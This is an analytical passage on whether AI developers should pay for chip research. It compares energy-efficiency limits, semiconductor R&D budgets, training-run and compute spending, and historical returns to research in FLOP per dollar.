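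Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed often doesn't double the useful computation a buyer gets. If a job spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for data, doubling the arithmetic speed makes the job only a third faster. For such jobs, research on memory and networks may be worth more than research on arithmetic. One example is a network switch that adds up the results from many chips as they pass through, which Dally says halves the traffic.

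How much of the peak speed a developer gets also depends on software. Dally reports that Nvidia made the H100 chip 2.5 to 3 times faster on a standard set of benchmarks within six months of its first results, without changing the hardware.

### The energy limit of present transistors

Even if engineers solve all of these problems, physics sets a limit on how little energy an operation can use. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated it for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

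energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is a measure of how much charge a wire takes up at a given voltage.

The switching term starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A transistor operating that close to the limit would make constant errors, so Ho and colleagues allowed for 10 to 100 times as much energy or more. They based the number of switches on a 4-bit multiplier design that needs about 300 transistors. Around a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. Their upper value of 3,000 allows for control circuits.

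For the wires, they compared present values with what might be possible:

| Quantity | Today | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire length per transistor (nanometres) | about 240 | 12.5 to 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | about 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

They set aside leakage, the current that seeps through idle transistors. It once looked like a growing problem, but a change in transistor shape in the 2010s cut it drastically.

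Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the energy each time. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a limit five times higher or lower would be unsurprising.

The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the limit for 4-bit operations, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit operations is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves, which leaves room for between seven and eight doublings of efficiency.

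Real chips don't gain that much from shorter numbers. The B300 is only about six times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Calculated from its peak speed and rated power, its efficiency is about 1.3 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, which is 370 times below the limit. So there is at least as much room for improvement as the 2023 comparison suggested, but some of it is savings from short numbers that chipmakers haven't yet achieved.

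It is much less clear that anyone can get near the limit. At the middle of the assumed ranges, wires are about five times shorter than today's, and capacitance and voltage are each about a third of today's. The lower voltage alone cuts the energy roughly eightfold. Together, the three changes would reduce the energy spent on wires about 130-fold. But Ho and colleagues report that capacitance per metre stayed the same from 2007 to 2022. They also cite an industry roadmap in which the spacing of transistor gates shrinks only from 48 nanometres (the spacing in a "3-nanometre" process) to 38 by 2037. They consider the roadmap pessimistic because physics allows much smaller transistors, but it does describe what the industry thought it could build.

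An Nvidia test chip suggests what better design can do with existing transistors. Dally reports that it reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule on a 5-nanometre process, about seven times the B300's figure. This was under favourable conditions, with half the input numbers equal to zero and the voltage at the bottom of the chip's range. Chips run slowly at low voltage, so a developer would need more of them to do the same work in the same time.

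### From energy to dollars

Energy use limits FLOP per dollar because even a free chip needs electricity. For now that limit is far away. Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, against $30,000 for the chip.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, turns the energy limit into a maximum for hardware. It measures hardware by the operations a chip can do in a year for each dollar of its price. The starting value is an H100 that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and costs about $40,000, which works out to roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. For the maximum, Epoch AI assumed that electricity gets ten times cheaper and falls to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules:

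5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule × 3.6 × 10⁸ joules per dollar ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar

Spreading this over ten years of use gives 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar, a 100,000-fold improvement.

That figure is too generous as a measure of what chip research could achieve. The energy limit is for 4-bit numbers, but the starting value is for 16-bit ones. Cheaper electricity would have to come from the power industry. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the chips. Correcting these one at a time, with rounded figures, gives:

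| Assumption | Maximum FLOP per year per dollar | Gain over 10¹⁸ | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*'s default | 10²³ | 100,000 | 17 |
| 16-bit numbers at both ends | 10²² | 10,000 | 13 |
| Electricity also stays at 10 cents | 10²¹ | 1,000 | 10 |
| Electricity is also only a tenth of total cost | 10²⁰ | 100 | 7 |

The figure in the last row is close to the 207-fold gain in energy efficiency because FLOP per dollar can rise only as fast as FLOP per joule if electricity's price and share of the cost both stay the same.

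The calculation combines the best possible energy efficiency with the cheapest possible energy. Epoch AI also concedes that other bottlenecks could appear before either limit, and that it is unclear whether both limits can be reached at once. The two might conflict because the cheapest electricity may be available only at certain hours, and a developer who waits for it leaves expensive chips idle. Slow, low-voltage chips save energy but require more silicon. To allow for such problems, Epoch AI lets the maximum vary by a factor of 100 in either direction.

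Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that chip technology could improve about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, if chips approach Landauer's limit. They expect only about a hundredfold improvement within the current kind of technology, in line with Ho and colleagues. The larger estimate is roughly what the minimum of 30 switches per operation would give if each switch used only Landauer's minimum energy and the wires used none. Achieving that improvement would require a very different kind of hardware.

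The case for paying for research depends on only one more doubling, and all of these estimates leave room for several. In *GATE*, progress slows as it approaches the maximum, but the first doubling barely slows it. A buyer in the next few years is therefore much more likely to run into engineering and cost problems than physical limits.

### The cost of transistors

For decades, each new process made transistors smaller and cheaper. But by many industry estimates, the cost of a transistor has barely fallen since the 28-nanometre process, which Nvidia used for the K20X. Factories for the newest processes cost tens of billions of dollars, and chipmakers recover that money by charging more for each wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut the dies.

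Cost per transistor is the price of an area of silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. If gate spacing shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometres and everything else shrinks with it, the same area holds about 1.6 times as many transistors. If the price of that area rose by just over 3% a year from 2022 to 2037, the increase would cancel the whole saving. Stacking transistors could fit more into the same area, but extra layers also cost money to make.

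FLOP per dollar could keep rising even if transistor costs stayed flat, because chips can still use fewer transistors per operation. Ho and colleagues calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Even after allowing for the parts of the chip that do other work, they estimated an overhead of about a factor of ten. Some of this overhead is memory and control circuitry that every chip needs, so research on leaner designs could remove only part of it.

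Memory also makes up most of the cost of a chip's components, leaving processor silicon a smaller share. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that a shortage is already raising memory prices. A developer could pay for a better processor and then lose the savings to higher memory prices.

### The newest hardware

Nvidia's newest chip generation, Rubin, is evidence that large gains are still possible without using shorter numbers. Nvidia gives its speed as 35 petaFLOPS (35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for training with 4-bit numbers, which is 3.5 times Blackwell's speed and about 2.5 times that of the later B300. These gains are per chip, so the gain per dollar will be smaller if Rubin costs more.

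Dally thinks each generation of chips now needs new ideas. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's account of the 2023 talk, Merritt contrasts this with an earlier time when engineers could rely on the physics of smaller and faster transistors. In 2026 Dally still saw room for "a bunch of doublings", but expected less from future manufacturing processes and more from chip design. One candidate is logarithmic number formats, which turn multiplication into addition. With 4 bits, their worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for the usual format. But adding such numbers is harder, and the usual format is nearly as good, so logarithmic formats aren't widely used.

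The limit that Ho and colleagues estimated doesn't apply to analog circuits, optical links, chips that compute inside their memory, or reversible computing, so these more radical approaches could get past it. Reversible computing recovers most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat each time they switch, but Ho and colleagues note that it would require substantial redesign and is very hard to do in digital CMOS. According to the published summary of the 2026 talk, Dally doesn't consider non-silicon computing competitive yet. Nvidia has an interest in that view, but a developer that needs chips within a few years would still be taking a large risk by relying on any of these technologies.

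## Chip research budgets and AI computing budgets compared

In 2022, by Davidson's round figures, the semiconductor industry spent $70 billion on research, over three times the $20 billion that AI developers spent on chips. By 2026, AI chip purchases had grown about twentyfold, while research spending had probably less than doubled. Buyers now spend about three times as much on AI chips as the industry spends on improving chips of every kind.

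### Three circles of hardware research

The amount of hardware research depends on what is counted. The narrowest definition covers only the design of AI chips. A broader one covers all semiconductor research, including manufacturing processes, memory, and chips for phones, cars and other products. The broadest also includes the electronics and materials research that chipmakers use.

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives three estimates of yearly research spending, each covering a broader field than the last. The narrowest, for AI chips, is a few billion dollars. Davidson guessed this figure from Nvidia, which spent about $4 billion on research in 2021 and had an estimated 80% of the AI chip market. He didn't know how much of the $4 billion went to AI chips. The middle estimate is $70 to $80 billion. The broadest is $400 billion, based on the computing and electronics industries' 20% share of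 the world's research spending of about $2 trillion.

The most relevant definition of chip research depends on how soon the buyer needs the chips. Over a few years, most of the gain comes from adapting existing manufacturing processes to AI, so Davidson thought the narrow definition was more relevant. An entirely new kind of computing would depend on physics and materials research that no chip company pays for. Davidson's model uses the middle definition throughout, so it may underestimate progress in the short term and overestimate it in the long term.

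### What the companies spend

Nvidia's research spending rose from $8.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 to $12.9 billion the next year and $18.5 billion the year after that. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion. Research made up 80% of operating expenses in the last full fiscal year. If that share still holds, Nvidia spent about $7.4 billion on research in the quarter, an annual rate of nearly $30 billion.

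Nvidia's revenue has grown even faster than its research spending. Research's share of revenue fell from 14% in the year to January 2024 to 9% two years later, and to a little over 6% in the latest quarter. Nvidia could afford to spend more, since it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, almost four times its estimated research spending.

The other large companies are easiest to compare in 2024. These figures come from their annual accounts, converted to dollars at that year's exchange rates:

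| Company | Research spending, 2024 | Share of revenue | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $26 billion | 12% | Phones, televisions and appliances as well as chips |
| Intel | $16.5 billion | 31% | Processor design and its own manufacturing processes |
| Nvidia | $12.9 billion | 10% | Mostly chips, networks and their software |
| Broadcom | $9.3 billion | 18% | Custom AI chips, network chips and business software |
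| AMD | $6.5 billion | 25% | Processors and AI chips |
| TSMC | $6.4 billion | 7% | Manufacturing processes and packaging |
| ASML | $4.7 billion | 15% | Lithography machines |

Most of this money doesn't go to AI chips. Intel spent the most on research specifically for chips, but sold few AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, but spends less on research than AMD, which owns no factories. A dollar of research at one company can therefore matter far more to an AI developer than a dollar at another, and a combined total doesn't show this difference.

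Under the narrow definition of chip research, Nvidia's spending for 2026 is probably about $28 billion over its fiscal year. Adding half of AMD's and Broadcom's 2024 spending brings the total to about $35 billion. That is likely too low because it omits the chip teams at Google, Amazon and other large buyers, which don't publish their costs. It is still several times the few billion that Davidson guessed for 2021.

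AI developers do very little of this research. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* cites a November 2026 report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 15 people on its custom-chip team. Even at $1 million per person per year, the team would cost $15 million a year, about 0.04% of what Anthropic was then spending on computation.

### An estimate for the whole industry

The middle circle is harder to update, because chip sales have grown so abruptly that research as a share of revenue is no longer a reliable guide. In Davidson's figures, research is about 13% of industry revenue ($70 billion out of $550 billion). Sales have since risen from $630.5 billion in 2024 to $791.7 billion in 2025, according to SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026). WSTS, the industry's statistics body, projects $1.5 trillion for 2026, as quoted in IPMI's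 *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026). Two years earlier, WSTS had expected only $738.6 billion for 2026 (SIA, 2025).

If research spending had stayed at 13% of revenue, it would be about $190 billion in 2026. That is almost certainly too high, because Nvidia received much of the new revenue and the share of its revenue it spends on research has more than halved. Starting at $80 billion in 2022 and adding 5% a year, the growth rate Davidson expected without a surge of interest in AI, gives a low estimate of $97 billion. But Nvidia's annual research spending alone has risen by about $19 billion since early 2024, more than the $17 billion that 5% growth would have added for the entire industry over four years. A reasonable working figure for 2026 is $120 billion, though the true number could easily be $20 billion lower or $40 billion higher.

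A total of $120 billion implies that spending on chip research has grown about 11% a year since 2022, or perhaps 7 to 8% after inflation. That is faster than Davidson's 5% but well below the 17% forecast for after "wake up", even though spending on AI chips has grown extremely fast.

Research spending is also growing unevenly across companies. Davidson found that before the boom, it grew 17 to 19% a year at both Nvidia and ASML, but only 4 to 5% at TSMC. Nvidia's has since grown more than 40% a year. If manufacturing research doesn't keep up with chip design, the design companies will have to find more of their gains in circuits and number formats, where they have already taken several of the easiest steps.

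There is no comparable recent estimate for the broadest category of research spending. Davidson's estimate of $400 billion would grow to nearly $500 billion in 2026 at 5% a year. Much of that pays for products such as phones and laptops, so it is best treated as an upper bound for spending on research that could improve chips.

Public research programmes change these totals only slightly. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the largest American programme, set aside about $39 billion to subsidise factories and $11 billion for research over five years. The research part comes to about $2 billion a year, less than 2% of the industry's own spending.

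### Factories and double counting

The CHIPS Act funds factories as well as research, though people often quote its total as research spending. Company announcements are easy to misread in the same way. A new factory lets a company make more chips of a kind it already knows how to make. In 2024 TSMC spent about $30 billion on factories and equipment, nearly five times its research budget. Sales of chipmaking equipment reached $135 billion in 2025, according to SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association. That is more than the whole industry spends on research. Extra factories can make chips cheaper by relieving a shortage, but research spending is the relevant figure for a buyer who needs a better chip.

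Each larger total includes the smaller ones, so adding $35 billion, $120 billion and $500 billion would count Nvidia's research three times. Joint projects create a smaller overlap. When Google pays Broadcom to help design a TPU, both companies can report the same engineering work as research.

Research spending also overlaps with spending on computation. First, chip companies use a lot of computation themselves. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* lists "compute and infrastructure costs" among the main reasons its operating expenses rose, so some of its research budget goes to running AI chips. Second, even a developer that spends its entire budget on chips is paying for research, though it doesn't decide how much or what kind. A little over 6 cents of each dollar Nvidia receives goes to its own research, and part of what it pays TSMC and the memory makers goes to theirs.

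### What a final training run costs

The trillion-dollar argument compares research with a single training run. No developer has published the cost of its largest run of 2026, but there is good evidence on how much of a developer's budget goes to such runs.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research computation when they listed their shares. A final run is the one that produces a released model. Denain and Wu started with the number of operations in each company's final runs and converted it to dollars:

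cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × fraction of peak × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s takes about 11 million chip-hours if the chips average 25% of that peak. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu didn't know the real prices or speeds, so they drew them at random from plausible ranges, with rents mostly between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour.

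| Company | Period | Spending on research computation | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to smaller-scale experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it depends on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

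Three companies are too few to establish how the share spent on final runs varies. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can learn from others which ideas work. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Still, final runs took a minority of spending at companies of very different sizes, and estimates of 10 or 20% would have to be hugely wrong for the true share to be a majority.

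OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the company's total spending on computation triples each year. If final runs kept their share of that spending, they would cost about $4.5 billion in 2026. The largest run would be some part of that, so $2 billion is a reasonable guess for its cost, though $1 billion or $4 billion would be unsurprising. The guess could be too low if developers now put a larger share into one run, or too high if serving users takes up a growing share of the budget.

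### Why the whole computing budget counts

A developer spends far more on its other computation than on its largest training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. It spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025 and $433 million in all of 2023.

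If chips became twice as fast at the same price and power draw, a developer would save $1 billion on a $2 billion training run. OpenAI would save $25 billion across its whole $50 billion computing budget if it did the same work as before. A developer that compared the cost of chip research only with the savings on its largest run would miss 96% of this benefit.

In practice, the developer would probably do more computing instead of saving the money. The case for chip research still holds, because the developer would choose the extra computing only if it were worth at least as much as the savings.

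Several factors reduce the benefit. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the time a chip spends waiting for memory or idle during debugging. Better chip designs also don't speed up the chips a developer already has, though this matters less while budgets grow this fast. If a developer triples its computation in a year, at least two thirds of next year's computation will run on chips it doesn't have yet.

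Contracts may matter more, since Anthropic rents most of its computation. Its amended share prospectus lists about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion before 2031. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. A week before the amended prospectus, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) had reported a smaller total, although the two figures may not cover the same contracts.

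One developer has promised to spend close to a trillion dollars, mostly on computation it hasn't received yet. Chip research done now could increase how much computation that money buys if the contracts are for data center space and power, because the developer could then install the best chips available at the time. It would gain nothing from the research under contracts for a fixed number of today's chips at a fixed price.

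A computing bill can also rise for reasons unrelated to chip technology. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term computation rented at higher prices. A buyer in that position might save more by ordering capacity earlier than through any research it could pay for.

### The cloud companies and the yearly chip bill

The companies that build most of the data centers spend much more than the developers who rent them. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies' capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets, would reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027. These companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, and Epoch had predicted $155.1 billion in February. To reach $770 billion, they would have to average $205 billion in each of the remaining quarters.

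Other totals differ because they cover different kinds of spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's figure at nearly $700 billion and noted that some of it goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Gartner (2026) forecast more than $1.3 trillion for AI infrastructure as a whole.

This pace of spending may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building. Chip research would have to compete with this spending for funds.

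Better chips directly affect the part of this spending that buys chips, and Nvidia's data center revenue is a convenient measure of that part. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that this revenue was $193.7 billion in the year to January 2026. It was $75.2 billion in the next quarter and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company forecasts total revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027. If data centers keep their share of about 93% of total revenue, Nvidia's data center revenue for the year to January 2027 will be about $390 billion.

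This total includes networking equipment and leaves out chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and others. In late 2025 these two errors roughly cancelled out. Purchases of AI chips from all major makers totaled $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, and Nvidia's data center revenue for nearly the same months was $62.3 billion. The errors may cancel out less closely now, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. A round $400 billion is therefore a fair estimate for 2026, though it is more likely too low than too high.

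The developers' budgets, the cloud companies' capital spending and Nvidia's revenue overlap, so adding them together would count some of the same money two or three times. When Anthropic rents a Google data center, its rent pays Google back for chips that Google has already counted as capital spending. If Google bought the chips from Nvidia, the same money also appears in Nvidia's revenue.

Higher spending has so far increased the supply of computation somewhat more than better chips have. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending must grow by about 68% a year to account for the rest of the increase. By that rough division, higher spending accounts for nearly three fifths of the growth.

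### How research compares with each budget

The table divides spending on each circle of research by each of three measures of the cost of AI computation. A value of 2 means that research spending is twice the cost named at the top of the column.

| Research spending in 2026 | Largest single run ($2 billion) | OpenAI's yearly computation ($50 billion) | Industry's yearly AI chip purchases ($400 billion) |
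|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design ($35 billion) | 18 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| All semiconductor research ($120 billion) | 60 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Electronics and materials ($500 billion) | 250 | 10 | 1.3 |

In 2022, the first ratio in the middle row would have been about 7,000, based on $70 billion of chip research and a $10 million training run for PaLM. The ratio has since fallen more than a hundredfold, almost entirely because training runs have become more expensive. But chip research still costs far more than any single run, so a developer that thinks only about its next model has no reason to pay for a large part of that research.

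If the buyers of AI chips together moved a tenth of their chip spending to research, they would add $40 billion a year. That would raise total spending on semiconductor research by a third or, if it all went to AI chip design, more than double research spending in that area. Whether the resulting improvement would make up for buying a tenth fewer chips depends on how much progress each dollar of research brings.

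A trillion-dollar run is about 500 times as expensive as the largest run of 2026. If spending on the largest run tripled every year, it would reach a trillion dollars in a little under six years, but that pace would be very hard to sustain. Under the estimates above, the largest run takes about 4% of OpenAI's computing budget. At that share, a trillion-dollar run would require a yearly budget of $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world's output. Davidson's trillion-dollar figure assumes that the world spends $10 trillion a year on computation and puts a tenth of it into one run.

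A trillion-dollar yearly budget is much closer. OpenAI would need to multiply its 2026 spending by 20, which would take less than three years at its recent growth rate. OpenAI has internally forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of data center capacity for 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt costs $38 billion to build, so 12 gigawatts would cost about $456 billion in construction and equipment. Epoch projects that the large cloud companies together will spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

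## How much progress has each dollar of research brought?

Chips have improved for more than fifty years while research budgets grew. Davidson's model summarizes that history with the returns parameter r, which is how many times FLOP per dollar doubled with each doubling of the research stock. Most estimates of r fall between 4 and 7, which would make chip research unusually productive. It is much less certain that a buyer who paid for extra research would get the same returns, because other things grew over those years too.

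### Why each doubling costs more than the last

In Davidson's model, FLOP per dollar varies as the research stock S to the power r:

FLOP per dollar = c × Sʳ

The constant c only sets the units. Doubling S multiplies FLOP per dollar by 2ʳ, which is about 37 if r is 5.2, Davidson's central estimate. At that value of r, doubling FLOP per dollar requires raising S by a factor of 2^(1/r), or about 1.14.

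If the research stock starts at 100 units, the first doubling of FLOP per dollar takes 14.3 units of new research and brings the stock to 114.3. Each later doubling also requires the stock to grow by 14.3%, so the second takes 16.3 units and the third takes 18.6. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

| r | Cost of each doubling, compared with the one before | Cost of the eleventh doubling, compared with the first |
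|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1,024 |
| 2.6 | 1.31 | 14 |
| 4.3 | 1.17 | 5.0 |
| 5.2 | 1.14 | 3.8 |
| 7.1 | 1.10 | 2.7 |

With r at 5.2, doublings still arrive at regular intervals as long as yearly spending grows 14% during each one. If spending stays flat, each doubling takes 14% longer than the last.

The model also gives a simple way to estimate r. Taking logarithms and looking at how both sides change over time gives:

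growth of FLOP per dollar = r × growth of the research stock

So r is one growth rate divided by the other. This is exact only for continuous growth rates, which compound at every instant. A continuous rate of 53% a year equals an annual rate of 70%, because e^0.53 is 1.70. The two kinds of rate are nearly equal when growth is slow, but FLOP per dollar grows fast enough that mixing them noticeably distorts r.

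### Research effort behind Moore's law

The best-known study of chip research effort is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). It measures how much research it took to sustain Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year, which the paper assumes had stayed constant since 1971.

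"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, including once-important companies such as Fairchild. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, it uses patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. It then divides each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of skilled researchers the money could have hired.

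By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same, so research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, fell by a factor of 18. That is a fall of 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

The 18-fold fall is less alarming when spread over the progress made in that time. Over 43 years, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times, while yearly research effort doubled only 4.2 times. Dividing the two gives an r of about 5.2, and each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. (Bloom and colleagues use yearly effort instead of a stock, but the two grow at the same rate if growth is steady for long enough.)

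Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier draft that reported a 25-fold rise in researchers, objected to the claim that ideas were getting harder to find. It pointed out that chips were by then 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. By that measure, each researcher was achieving far more than before. But for a buyer of computation, doublings are the right measure, because each one is worth as much as doubling the budget, however good the chips already are.

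Diminishing returns are also much milder in semiconductors than in nearly every other field that Bloom and colleagues measured. For the whole American economy, their figures imply that each doubling of productivity takes about 11 times as much research as the one before. For corn yields, the factor is between 23 and 150, depending on which research they included. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because companies increased research so fast that they used up the easier improvements sooner.

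### Davidson's estimates for FLOP per dollar

Transistor counts aren't FLOP per dollar, so Davidson repeated the exercise with the quantity a buyer cares about. The research data came from one of Bloom and colleagues' narrower measures, which Davidson adjusted for inflation instead of wages and added up into a stock. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives four results, all with continuous growth rates:

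| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of research stock | r (first rate divided by second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

The first three rows depend on only three values of FLOP per dollar, for 1970, 2008 and 2018, which Davidson read from Cotra's forecast. With so few values, small errors in any of them matter. If the 2018 value were 25% higher, r for 2008 to 2018 would be 4.7 instead of 4.3. The last row's output data are more reliable because they come from Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs. Its research data are weaker, since Davidson had to extend the series beyond 2015 by assuming that recent growth continued.

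Davidson chose the GPU figure, 5.2, as the median estimate. Returns might recover towards their long-run average, or they might already be worse than in the decade after 2008.

The 5.2 from Moore's law is weak confirmation, because the match is partly luck and both calculations use research data from the same study. Over nearly the same period that Bloom and colleagues used, Davidson's method gives 6.7, because FLOP per dollar grew much faster than transistor counts.

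### The same division for 2023 to 2025

Davidson expected progress to slow in the 2020s because growth in yearly research spending had fallen from about 10% a year to 4–5%, and the growth of the stock was gradually falling towards that rate. With the stock growing at 5% and r at 5.2, FLOP per dollar would grow at a continuous rate of 26%, or 30% a year, and then more slowly.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025 is much higher, at 49% a year, which is a continuous rate of 40% (ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40).

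The stock's growth rate is harder to estimate. In any year, it equals that year's research spending divided by the stock. If the industry spent $80 billion in 2022 and the stock was growing at 5.4%, the stock was about $1.5 trillion. If spending then rose by 7 to 8% a year after inflation, in line with the rough estimate of $120 billion for 2026, the stock would have grown at about 5.6% a year from 2023 to 2025. Faster spending has changed the growth rate little so far because one year's research is small compared with all the research before it.

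| Measure of progress, 2023–2025 | Continuous growth | r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 40% | 7.1 |
| Low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval | 31% | 5.5 |
| High end of the interval | 51% | 9.1 |
| Central estimate, with the GB300 scored at 8 bits | 34% | 6.0 |

(Dividing the yearly figure of 49% by 5.6% would give 8.8, which is wrong because it mixes a yearly rate with a continuous one.)

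The predicted slowdown didn't happen. With r at 5.2 and the stock growing at 5.6%, FLOP per dollar should have grown about 34% a year, slightly below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. But growth above that rate is weak evidence that returns have improved, because most of the growth came with a single change of chip generation. r would be about 1 if estimated only from the nearly flat stretch before mid-2024, and about 12 if estimated only from the year in which Epoch AI's average roughly doubled. Returns to research surely didn't change that much in a few months. Part of the jump also came from buyers paying less for each piece of silicon.

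Another possible explanation is that research moved towards AI chips. Davidson warned that a narrower measure of research could reverse the forecast, since spending on AI chip design might speed up even as research across the industry slowed. Nvidia's research budget has grown more than 40% a year since early 2024.

### Did the research cause the progress?

All these estimates divide one trend by another, which is possible for any two quantities that grow exponentially. If the world economy grew 3% a year while FLOP per dollar grew 28%, the same method would give an r of about 9. Nobody would conclude that doubling world output makes chips 500 times better. Bloom and colleagues assumed that progress was constant, so their data can't show whether research drives progress. Testing this requires a period when the growth of research changed.

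Davidson's data include one such change after 2008, when growth of the research stock fell from 8.5% to 5.4%. If r had stayed at 7.1, growth in FLOP per dollar would have fallen from 61% to about 38%. It actually fell to 23%, so slower research growth would account for about 60% of the drop. Davidson considers this a reason to prefer the model to a simple trend over time.

This is only a modest reason. In the mid-2000s, chipmakers also became unable to lower the voltage much each time they shrank transistors, which would have slowed progress however much they spent. And from 2023 to 2025, FLOP per dollar grew faster while the industry's research stock kept growing at about the same rate. That leaves one episode for and one against, and both have other plausible explanations.

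Progress may also lead to more research spending. Better chips bring in more revenue, which pays for more research, and Nvidia increased its budget after its sales took off. This feedback makes the historical relationship between spending and progress look stronger than the effect of research alone. Research is still necessary, since someone has to design every new chip and develop every new process, but it's uncertain how much faster the improvements would have come with more money.

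#### Learning from production

Factories also get better with practice. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an airplane fell by a fixed percentage each time total production doubled. Chipmakers also learn as they produce more, for example how to get more working chips from each wafer. This pattern, now called Wright's law, could explain part of the trend that Davidson credited to research.

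If both matter, the growth of FLOP per dollar is the sum of two parts:

growth of FLOP per dollar = r × growth of research stock + w × growth of total production

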